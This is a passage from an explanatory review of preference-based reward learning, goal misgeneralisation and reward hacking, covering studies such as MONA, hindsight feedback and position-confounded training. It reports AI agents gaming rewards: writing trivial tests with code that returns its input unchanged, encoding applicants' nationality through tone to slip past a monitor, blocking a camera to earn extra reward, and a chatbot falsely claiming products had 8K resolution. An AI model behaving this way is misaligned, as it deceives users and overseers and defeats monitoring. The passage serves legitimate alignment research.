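*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) objects that the optimal advantage does not take into account which policy produced the clip. It evaluates each action as though the best policy would take over right after it. If a data set mixes clips from experts and beginners, a learner may attribute the beginners' poor results to bad luck. The paper defines regret as V\*(s) − Q^π(s, a), where π is the policy that produced the clip, and labels each clip with its policy. Like the dog trainers' feedback, this measure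 depends on the learner's behaviour, but it still compares that behaviour with the best policy.

On six simulated robot-arm tasks, with four sets of comparisons for each, the method had a higher success rate than contrastive preference learning in 22 of the 24 cases. It had a higher success rate than a method that does learn a reward function in 14 of the 24. A program had labelled the clips by estimated regret, so these results concern how to learn from such judgements, not whether people judge clips this way. The robots also faced the same tasks in testing as in training.

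### Chat models and a discount factor of zero

A chat model's reply can be treated as a single action, and the user's next message as the world's response. To train the model, developers ask people to compare replies, fit a reward model to their choices, and adjust the chat model to produce replies that score highly. Knox and colleagues point out that leaving out the scores of later replies in effect sets γ to 0, although a conversation can go on for many turns. They give ChatGPT and DeepMind's Sparrow as examples.

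This is hard to justify if the scores are rewards. A clip with only one action has no later rewards to discount, so people's choices contain no information about γ, even though γ can change which behaviour is best.

If people judge by regret, the difficulty disappears. The learned function is then an advantage, and the reply with the highest advantage is the best one for the whole conversation, whatever γ is. Someone who prefers a clarifying question to a hasty answer has already taken into account the better answer that will follow. The code is the same under both interpretations. (The model also writes each reply one token at a time, but Knox and colleagues treat that as a way of searching for a good reply, separate from the exchange with the user.)

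The comparisons cannot show which interpretation is right, because a flexible function of the prompt and reply fits them equally well under either one. The evidence that people judge by regret also comes from comparisons involving delivery vans, not chat replies. If the regret interpretation is correct, the reward model has learned which replies are good given how the raters expected conversations to continue. It would be less useful for planning a long conversation with users who respond differently. Knox and colleagues give better performance when transitions change as one reason to learn a true reward function for chat models, but they expect learning one to be difficult for such complex tasks.

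In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) use regret to train models on the steps of a written answer. Their method, RePO, scores a step partly by how well the model being trained predicts the steps that followed. They compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

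With a 4-billion-parameter base model, RePO did better than DPO on four of five mathematics tests, but KTO, which assumes people weigh losses more heavily than gains, did better than RePO on all five. With a smaller model, RePO did better than KTO on four of the five. The mathematics comparisons came from checking whether answers were correct, so even a clear win for RePO would not have shown that people judge by regret.

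RePO seemed to favour finished solutions without extra training to do so. Kim and colleagues cut the endings off correct solutions and added 30,000 training pairs in which the complete version was marked as better. The added pairs raised the smaller DPO model's accuracy on a test of school mathematics from 72.6% to 77.7%, while the RePO model stayed at about 80%.

### Changing how people judge

People can judge by regret only if they have some idea of the best way to do the task. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, argue that people may not know this. They assume that a person adds the rewards in the clip to a rough estimate of how well the agent she is watching would do afterwards. This requires less knowledge, but her choices still depend on what she expects to happen after the clip. A program that assumed partial return would again wrongly count some of her expectations as rewards.

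Researchers can also try to make people's judgements fit the program. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught one group of ten people to compare clips by partial return and another ten by regret. On the delivery task, each group's choices fitted the model it was taught better than an untrained group's choices did.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated the experiment with new groups, who learned the method on the delivery task and then judged a spaceship on its way to Earth. Only the training in partial return carried over. They suspect that calculating regret and learning a new task was too tiring. The regret model also fitted the untrained group's choices fairly well already, which left less room for improvement and agrees with the 2022 result. The statistical tests treat each choice as a separate sample, so with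 ten people in a group the p-values are probably too low.

Changing only the question had smaller effects. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people's choices significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" moved them slightly, but not significantly, towards regret.

If people can learn to judge in either way, a trainer could collect both kinds of judgement, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest using the example of a lottery. Judgements by partial return show that winning is better than losing, while judgements by regret show that buying a ticket is a bad decision. A learner that knew only that buying was bad would keep refusing tickets even after the odds improved enough to make them worth buying, because it wouldn't know what winning was worth.

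## When the goal and a misleading cue always appear together in training

A program that learns a reward from people's comparisons of clips can learn the wrong one even when people judge every clip exactly as the method assumes. Suppose a lamp hangs over the robot's goal in all the clips. People choose the clips in which the robot reaches the goal, but the robot also reaches the lamp in those clips, so a reward for reaching the lamp explains their choices just as well. Even an agent with the correct reward can learn to head for the lamp, since doing so also earns that reward during training.

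Researchers call the mistake reward confusion when it is in the learned reward function, and goal misgeneralisation when the training reward was correct but the agent competently pursues a different goal in new situations.

### A reward model that passes its test

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied reward confusion in simulated robots. A two-jointed arm had to move its tip to a target, a second robot had to feed a patient with a spoon, and a third had to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. The researchers used each task's true reward to decide which of two recordings was better, so the comparisons contained no human error. To make the recordings, they ran a well-trained robot and replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones.

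They fitted a neural network to 52,326 of these comparisons, then trained a new robot using the network's output as its reward. The table compares this robot (new) with one trained on the true reward (reference).

| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Learned reward, new / reference | True reward, new / reference | Success rate, new / reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
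| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The reward models were correct on more than nine in ten new comparisons, but they gave higher scores to the robots that did badly. Poor training of the new robots cannot explain this, because those robots had found behaviour that the models scored very highly.

In nearly all the feeding recordings, the spoon was in front of the patient's face, where moving it back also brought it closer to the mouth. The model learned to reward moving the spoon back, and the new robot pushed it past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching recordings, the joints moved slightly faster when performance was good, so the model gave a small bonus for speed. The new arm folded up and spun, moving far faster than any arm in the recordings.

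The environment was the same in training and testing, but the robots' own behaviour took them into unfamiliar situations. Training an agent to maximise a reward leads it to states where the reward is high, including those where it is high by mistake. The unseen comparisons came from the same kind of recordings as the training comparisons, so they contained no fast spinning that could have exposed the error.

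Collecting more comparisons of the same kind did not solve the problem. The reaching arm's true reward fell from −13.3 with 780 comparisons to −42.7 with 52,326, although its success rate rose from 4% to 10%. Larger networks did not reliably help either. Removing inputs irrelevant to the task, such as joint speeds, helped the reaching arm a great deal. It did not help the feeding robot, because the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the model needed.

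Mistakes in the judgements made the robots behave much worse, even though the models' accuracy on unseen comparisons stayed high. Some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

Missing information was just as harmful. When the reward model for the feeding task could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, succeeding in only 4% of attempts. When the model could observe the food, the robot succeeded in 97%. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% without observing the food, so the information was essential for learning the reward even though the robot could feed the patient without it.

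Tien and colleagues averaged their results over only three training runs, and the confusion did not appear in every task. For a simulated running robot, whose true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward was roughly right once the model had trained on 7,140 comparisons.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid worlds to study this problem and proposed a remedy. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water perfectly predicts success. A reward model that learns to reward still water assigns the maximum reward to an agent that never moves.

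Their method, IMPEC, picks the recording whose rank should provide the most information, much as Mindermann and colleagues' program chose its questions. The person then compares this recording with others to find its place in the ranking. That place shows how it compares with every other recording, so about five questions are enough to rank a new recording against 30 others.

In a grid with lava, the average return rose from 8.7 with ordinary preference learning to 17.7 with IMPEC, and in an empty grid from 12.9 to 18.1. Two of the six tasks showed hardly any gain. Each method was run five times, so the averages mostly reflect how often the agent learned the misleading cue, and Chen and colleagues describe their statistical evidence as not particularly strong. They also expect the method to be sensitive to mistaken judgements. IMPEC can work only if some recordings separate the cue from the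 goal, for example by showing an agent that stops in the wrong place.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles. The paper that introduced it, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes the goal as collecting the coin at the end of the level. Each level had a new layout, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

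In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on this game with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

The number of coins an agent collects can hide this failure, because the agent will hit some by accident as it runs through a level. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin less often than they calculated an agent would if it couldn't see the coin. The coin may therefore have influenced the agent somewhat, though much less than the way to the right did.

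Even "reach the end" may be too simple a description of what the agent learned, because two parts of it learned different things. The training algorithm has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, which shows that it had learned to go right rather than to reach the wall.

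A maze experiment in the same paper is a clearer example of an agent with the wrong goal than CoinRun, where going right is close to a stored move. The maze agent learned to reach a yellow line that appeared in a different place each time, so it had to find a route. When the researchers replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time, which it could not have done by repeating a fixed sequence of moves.

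Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test for this difference. It asks whether a path τ is easier to explain as the pursuit of some reward function R or as the output of some fixed rule d:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × prior(d)

If the first probability is higher and the agent scores badly on the true reward, the test counts the result as goal misgeneralisation. When a path constructed in a small grid led reliably to where the goal used to be, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that the path came from a goal-directed agent. The probability was 0.07 when the path came from a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck once the starting point changed. In larger worlds, the sums quickly become impossible to compute.

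### Which cue an agent picks up

Chance can decide which cue an agent follows. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents on a simpler version of the yellow-line maze, changing only the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and its training mazes. Yellow pixels combine red and green, so an agent can detect a yellow line by either colour. When the agents were offered a red line and a green line on a black background, they split roughly evenly between them.

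The apparent preference for colour over shape was therefore largely an arbitrary choice of colour channel. Some agents behaved much more strangely. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, though it still navigated mazes very well.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) systematically varied the agent's earlier training and found that it also matters. Their agents moved through mazes of eight by eight cells, losing 0.1 for each step and gaining 1 for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape. There were 12 objects, combining three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). The researchers trained one agent on each object, then trained a separate copy of each agent on each red or black object as a second goal. This gave 108 agents,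 12 with one goal and 96 with two.

Brown and Young then tested each agent in new mazes containing two objects. Adding the colour green and two new shapes made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and they ran 100 attempts for each pair. Training had never required the agents to choose between objects like these, so their choices could have been erratic.

To test this, the researchers scored every object for each agent using the Elo system, which is used to rate chess players. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.7% of pairs with a clear difference, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. This figure is an average over a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. The agents evidently had fairly consistent preferences among objects they had never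 had to choose between.

Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, probably because the walls were black too.

Goals from the first stage of training persisted. An agent that had learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still went for blue things and diamonds. The second stage did not discourage this, since its mazes contained no diamonds.

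If the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses, because its existing preference for red already led it to the new goal. For such pairs, reversing the order of training could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

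### A model of how early goals persist

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model that has only ten adjustable numbers per agent, compared with 4.8 million in the network. It assumes that an object's value is the sum of contributions from its features:

V = φ · Sw

φ lists the object's features and w is what the agent has learned. S, the saliency matrix, sets how strongly each feature affects learning and how far the agent confuses one feature with another. If the object is alone in the maze, the model predicts that the agent reaches it with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−V)).

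Training on a goal changes w in the direction that makes the agent more likely to reach it. An extra term, weighted by τ, rewards some randomness, so the value stops rising at 1/τ. If training continues to that point, the new w is

w_new = w_old + [ (1/τ − V_old) / |Sᵀφ|² ] × Sᵀφ

The goal's current value falls short of its target, 1/τ, by 1/τ − V_old. Training adds exactly this amount, dividing it among the goal's features according to their salience.

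A simplified example reproduces the main findings. It assumes that all features are equally salient and not confused with one another, that their values start at 0, and that training stops when the goal's value reaches 1.4, which is close to the fitted figure.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
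| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

In the last row, red is already worth 0.7 when the second stage begins, so only 0.7 is left to learn. Red and cross each gain half of that, which leaves cross with half the value it would have had without the earlier training. Blue and diamond keep their values because the formula changes only the values of the current goal's features.

Psychologists call a similar effect blocking. Once an animal has learned that a light predicts food, it learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. Rescorla's 1972 model of conditioning partly inspired Brown and Young's work.

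The model predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, without using any of its choices, which is harder than using Elo scores to fill in missing pairs. It still picked the preferred object in 88% of pairs with a clear difference, or 79% if we ignore the attempts in which the agent reached neither object. Brown and Young also measured the gap between predicted and actual choices with a loss that is 0 for perfect predictions.

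| Model | Loss on all agents | Fitted to one-goal agents, tested on two-goal agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Guesses all outcomes equally | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Scores fitted directly to each agent's choices had a loss of 0.092, the lowest that any such scores could achieve, so the full model closed nearly four fifths of the gap between guessing and that minimum. The earlier goal clearly matters, since the model that ignored it did much worse. There is less evidence that the order matters in general, because the model that ignored the order did almost as well on the full set, and Brown and Young acknowledge that order explains only a small part of the variation.

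They trained only one agent for each sequence of goals. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the random seed alone can reverse a preference, so the averages over many agents are more reliable than the comparisons between individual ones. All the agents used the same type of network and were trained on the same kind of task.

### A language model that learns to answer A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) created the same ambiguity for language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer at option A. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for choosing the correct option and using the right format. Every reward was accurate, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by always answering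 A.

On 135 new problems with shuffled answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about the same as guessing. When trained on shuffled answers instead, the same model got about 67% right. The effect varied widely between models, and larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy.

Some models still worked out the correct answer before choosing A. One problem asked how much more one juice box cost than another. A model correctly calculated $2, which was option D, but answered A.

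Mishra and colleagues counted such cases in two ways. A language-model judge found them in 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers, up from 6% after training on shuffled answers. A stricter check, which compared only the last number in the reasoning with the correct one, found them in 19%, up from none. The models clearly kept some of the ability their scores suggested they had lost, but how often they used it is uncertain. The training schedule may have contributed to the split. The models were trained first to give bare letters, then to answer before reasoning, and only in the last stage to reason first.

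The habit carried over to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose option A 72–80% of the time, compared with 24–32% after training on shuffled answers. The researchers also asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84% of 50 attempts when that was option A, and never when it was option B. The model seems to have learned to choose a position, and it showed no sign of preferring violence. This is closer to the robot with stored moves than to the agent that found its way to a yellow gem.

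A further 200 training steps with shuffled answers improved many models' results in mathematics, but some kept the habit elsewhere. Two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time on questions from other subjects. As with Brown and Young's agents, further training did not reliably remove what the models had already learned. The size of the remaining effect is uncertain because these questions were few and the killing question was a single prompt.

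### Whether there was a goal to miss

One might object that these agents did not miss the goal, because their training never defined it. Langosco and colleagues write that the maze agent misgeneralised if the designer meant it to collect lines, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek include the same condition. A designer who wanted it to collect yellow things would have considered it a success. Even in CoinRun, the original task description combined the coin with the end of the level.

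The best reply is that a reward function can cover situations that the training data do not. CoinRun's code gives 10 points for the coin wherever it is, so by that standard running past the coin is a failure, even in levels the agent has never encountered. This reply does not work for the yellow gem and the red line, because the original reward covered neither. In that case, the agent can be wrong only by the standard of what its designer wanted. Designers often want something definite that they never wrote down, as Alice did when she forgot about lava.

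The objection does show that the agents need not have reasoned badly, because they lacked information. Langosco and colleagues say that without this information, misgeneralisation is unavoidable unless the algorithm's built-in tendencies happen to match the designer's intention. Brown and Young avoid the dispute by predicting which object an agent will pursue, without deciding which it should pursue.

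### Adding the missing information

The simplest remedy is to separate the cue from the goal in some training worlds. Other kinds of variety do not help. CoinRun's levels already had thousands of different layouts, but the coin was at the end of every one. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

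The share of training examples that must separate the goal from the cue depends on the task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. In two of them, ordinary training produced the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of the mazes separated the intended goal from the cue. In the third, which had cheese on a dish, about 1% was enough.

Their own remedy uses a second program, the adversary, to choose the training mazes. The adversary looks for mazes where the agent has high regret, meaning that its return is far below the best possible. If the mouse heads for the corner, its regret is high when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing such mazes until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. An adversary that looked only for low returns could choose mazes where the cheese is unreachable, which would teach the mouse nothing.

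The agent in turn tries to minimise its worst-case regret, an objective known as minimax regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this rules out goal misgeneralisation. A policy that observes the whole maze could in principle be optimal in every maze, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. If training gets within ε of that, the agent's regret is at most ε in every maze, and therefore at most ε on average for any mixture of mazes it meets later.

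In practice the adversary has to find the revealing mazes and recognise them. All the adversarial methods produced mice that pursued the cheese even when only 1% of the mazes available to the adversary had it outside the corner. The best version succeeded in all three kinds of maze even when only one maze in 100,000 was revealing, but it used a separate program to calculate the best possible return. A more realistic version estimated this from the agent's best return so far in a maze, which underestimates the regret if the agent has never done well there. In a maze with keys and chests, that version did worse than ordinary training.

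If no available maze separates the cue from the goal, the adversary can help only if it can create one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the rare mazes the adversary selects, so their method is unsuitable for reward confusion. If the learned reward favours the cue, the adversary will look for mazes in which the agent fails to follow the cue, and training will strengthen the mistake. When designers doubt the reward itself, they can at least keep track of that uncertainty by inferring a range of possible rewards, as in inverse reward design.

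New feedback can correct the reward if it covers cases where the cue and the goal conflict. Brown and Young's model of their agents suggests that when a worthless second object is in the maze, training lowers the value of that object's features in proportion to how often the agent chooses it. The agent therefore learns most from a conflict while it is still choosing the worthless object.

Tien and colleagues had less success with their robots. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten recordings of the latest robot, compared them with each other and with the old recordings, and continued training the reward model and the robot. The robots still did badly. A penalty for straying from the original recordings made matters worse, because the robots exploited the penalty too. Tien and colleagues call their test of new comparisons preliminary, and a longer test might give different results.

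Cases where the goal and the cue conflict are hardest to provide when the cue is the grader's own judgement. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that an agent trained on labels that are always correct may learn to predict either the correct label or the label the engineer would give. Both strategies score perfectly in training. Telling them apart would require a question that the engineer gets wrong and a source of correct feedback on it.

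## How far ahead the agent and the evaluator look

A robot that plans ahead can get round a shut door by a detour its trainer doesn't know about. It can also find routes to a high score that she would reject. Suppose the robot gets a point whenever a sensor at G goes off, and a switch at C also sets it off. A robot that plans far enough ahead will go to C and press the switch for ever because, as with the detour, those steps lead to reward later.

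The agent's horizon is how far ahead it is trained to seek reward. The evaluator's horizon is how much of an action's consequences she sees or foresees when she scores it. The two can differ. For example, a trainer may think twenty moves ahead when she scores a robot that maximises only the reward from her next key press.

### Giving the foresight to the overseer

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, pairs an agent that looks only a short way ahead with an evaluator that looks further ahead. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score through several steps, none of which achieves anything alone, for example by walking to C in order to press the switch.

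An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected return, which includes the rewards of later steps. A MONA agent maximises only

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the overseer's approval, her estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. During training the agent still works through the whole task, and the overseer scores each action without looking at what it led to. The algorithm then treats each step in the record as a complete episode, so no later reward can reinforce an earlier action.

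Suppose that, on the map, the trainer's approval is 0.9 for stepping to A and 0.81 for stepping to B. The sensor gives no points for either step, so the robot goes to A. If it had once wandered to C and pressed the switch, the points would have reinforced pressing the switch but not walking to C. The trainer does not have to know about the switch for this to work. But if the door shuts and she doesn't know that B leads to G, she has no reason to approve of going to B, so the robot will not learn the detour.

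If γ is 1 and the overseer's approval equals the best return available from the next state, the two terms add up to Q\*(s, a), so an agent that looks only one step ahead behaves optimally. If she can estimate only how well she would do herself, the agent maximises Q^π for her policy π, and Farquhar and colleagues show that it then does at least as well as she would. It can surpass her, but it is unlikely to find a strategy whose point she cannot see. Their example is "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder until after the game, so an overseer would probably not have approved of it.

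### Three environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in one grid world and in two language-model tasks using Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the language-model tasks, both agents received the same scores for each step, and their training differed only in whether later rewards could reinforce earlier steps.

In the programming task, the model writes ten tests for a problem and then writes code to pass them. Another model scores the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning responded to a list-sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and submitting code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA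 agent wrote a normal sorting program. Over ten runs of each method, the agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning earned more training reward, but the MONA agents' code did better on hidden tests.

In the loan task, the model summarises an application and then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. The researchers invented the data so that the rewarded decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Comparing income with expenses predicted that decision only 70% of the time. The model scored 1 for the rewarded decision and −1 for the other, so its best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality.

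The agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then decide by the tone. Its score fell sharply when the researchers swapped the applicant's nationality but kept everything else the same, including the rewarded decision. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 with or without the swap. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so mentioning nationality earned a reward. The ordinary agent still hid its use of nationality, probably because the model already tended to avoid the subject.

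The grid world, Camera Dropbox, has two boxes and a hole. The researchers want the agent to push one box into the hole, but every box that goes in earns a reward of 1. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box before pushing both in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates for neural-network agents, from data that DeepMind released.

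| | Exploited the blocked camera | Pushed in one box as intended | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

MONA also trained the trick out of agents that had started out always blocking the camera, so its success did not depend on agents never discovering it. With a simpler planning algorithm, the researchers could set the agent's horizon to any number of steps. Longer horizons made the trick more common, but they also helped agents finish the task when the approval was noisy. Some intermediate horizons gave good performance without the trick. When blocking the camera took more boxes, a longer horizon was safe.

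A longer horizon does not always lead to exploitation. In an auction task that Farquhar and colleagues left out of the main comparison, agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes tried to collude but settled on the same honest bidding as the MONA agents.

### What a MONA agent learns about the goal

These experiments are good evidence that stopping later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps prevents multi-step reward hacking, but weaker evidence that an overseer could guide an agent through a long task. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and their approval scores reflected little foresight. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers computed approval from a policy that already did the task as intended, which a real overseer would not have.

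The hidden programming tests measured success on the same kind of task, and swapping nationalities revealed what the loan decisions depended on. Neither test shows whether an agent would find a new way to the goal. Knox and Stone closed Kermitbot's usual path to the water after training, but Farquhar and colleagues did not do the same with the usual path to the hole.

A MONA agent that stores only which steps the overseer approved will fail when the door shuts after training, as a robot with stored moves would. A neural network might instead learn what the approved steps have in common, including the goal they serve. MONA does not determine which of these the agent learns. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes an incentive for multi-step reward hacking but does not guarantee that a model won't attempt it for some other reason.

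MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, an agent could still write code that checks for each expected test and returns the stored answer. The agent still has an incentive to make its actions look better to the overseer than they are. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can detect such tricks more easily if each step is small. They do not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because it may make those systems less capable.

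### Approval that depends on results

The overseer must not base her approval on what actually happened. To show why, Farquhar and colleagues passed each loan summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the faulty end-of-task reward for the copy's decision as the approval. The agent still looked only one step ahead, but it again learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, because the frozen copy responded to the tone.

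They describe several ways to construct approval. The safest is for the overseer to imagine completing the task herself and approve only steps that would help her, which restricts the agent to plans she could carry out. A looser rule lets her judge how useful a step would be if the agent carried on, without seeing what the agent does next. She could also consult better forecasters, such as traders in a prediction market, but they might notice the hidden nationality and predict a high score without mentioning that she would object. If she watches the real result and passes the reward back, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

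Heath tried approval from simple learned classifiers, which estimated how likely a step was to belong to intended or to hacked behaviour. The best run never exploited the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

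### Judging after the consequences

Relying on the evaluator's foresight also has a weakness, because the agent may influence what the evaluator expects. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot sees the features of three products, but the customer has to ask about them. If she rates the conversation before using what she buys, she may reward the chatbot for raising false hopes.

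Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, delays the rating. The customer decides what to buy, a language model simulates what happens next, and then the customer rates the chatbot. The simulation can leave out the conversation, so the chatbot's praise for a product can't make it perform better in the simulation. During training, a language model also played the customer and the judge.

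The researchers scored the result by a "true utility". Buying nothing scores 0, and a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. A suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. These are the results for one model, Llama-2-7B:

| Feedback during training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
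| After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. The other chatbot said that none of the products had it.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use two versions of a newer model, Llama-3-8B, one trained with immediate feedback and the other with hindsight feedback. Right after the conversation, people rated them almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers learned whether the product met their needs, the average ratings were 2.65 for the immediate-feedback version and 3.71 for the hindsight version. The regret rates were 64% and 23%. The participants only tested finished models, so the study does not show how well human judges would use simulated outcomes.

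How much hindsight an evaluator needs depends on how quickly later consequences lose weight. If she sees N steps of the outcome, stopping there can distort her comparison of two policies by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 for N = 0, about 1.1 for N = 20 and about 0.05 for N = 50. The limit does not account for errors in the simulation, but a less accurate simulation by the chatbot's own model still produced a positive utility of 0.12.

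Liang and colleagues also tested whether training a model only on shopping generalised to unrelated tests of truthfulness and privacy. On one set of tasks about made-up facts, average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight. This suggests the model learned something about honesty that applied beyond shopping, though these tests did not require it to find a new route to a goal.

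Extending only the agent's horizon seems to help less. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes training an agent over whole conversations with simulated users. A reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the agent maximised the average score. The agent still exploited the reward model in some of the same ways as agents trained on single replies, such as by asking several questions at once. It had an incentive to consider later replies, but the evaluator still had no information about what the conversation led to.

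Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight feedback because it can bring multi-step hacking back, as their loan experiment shows. Its success in the shop is consistent with this, since the outcome there was whether the product met the customer's needs, which was close to what she wanted, and the chatbot could not change the product. In the loan task, the outcome score favoured the use of nationality. Hindsight helps when outcomes are a better guide than the evaluator's expectations, but it can do harm when the agent can exploit the way the evaluator measures outcomes.

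### Scoring each step or only the answer

Researchers who train language models to do mathematics face a similar choice. They can score every step of a solution (process supervision) or only the final answer (outcome supervision). In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared the two on school word problems. According to Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, the comparison found that scoring answers needed fewer labels but often produced unreliable reasoning, while scoring steps greatly reduced reasoning errors. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues got better results from feedback on steps than on answers alone. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) adds that choosing the most informative solutions for people to review made the process 2.6 times as efficient.

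Palandye and colleagues trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on school mathematics. Their step score was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in a reference solution. They tested accuracy on 1,319 new problems and checked the logic of the reasoning on 45 of them.

| Reward | Correct answers | Logically valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 53.75% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.73% | 22% |
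| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.10% | 60% |

The model rewarded only for its steps gave the most correct answers but the least valid reasoning, although the paper's abstract reports that it produced more valid steps. Its solutions were long and sometimes repeated or contradicted themselves. Its reasoning was valid in 10 of 45 solutions, compared with 18 of 45 for the model rewarded only for answers, so chance could explain the difference. Mixing the two rewards did not reliably help. A mixture with only 10% weight on the steps scored 49.3%, below the answer-only model.

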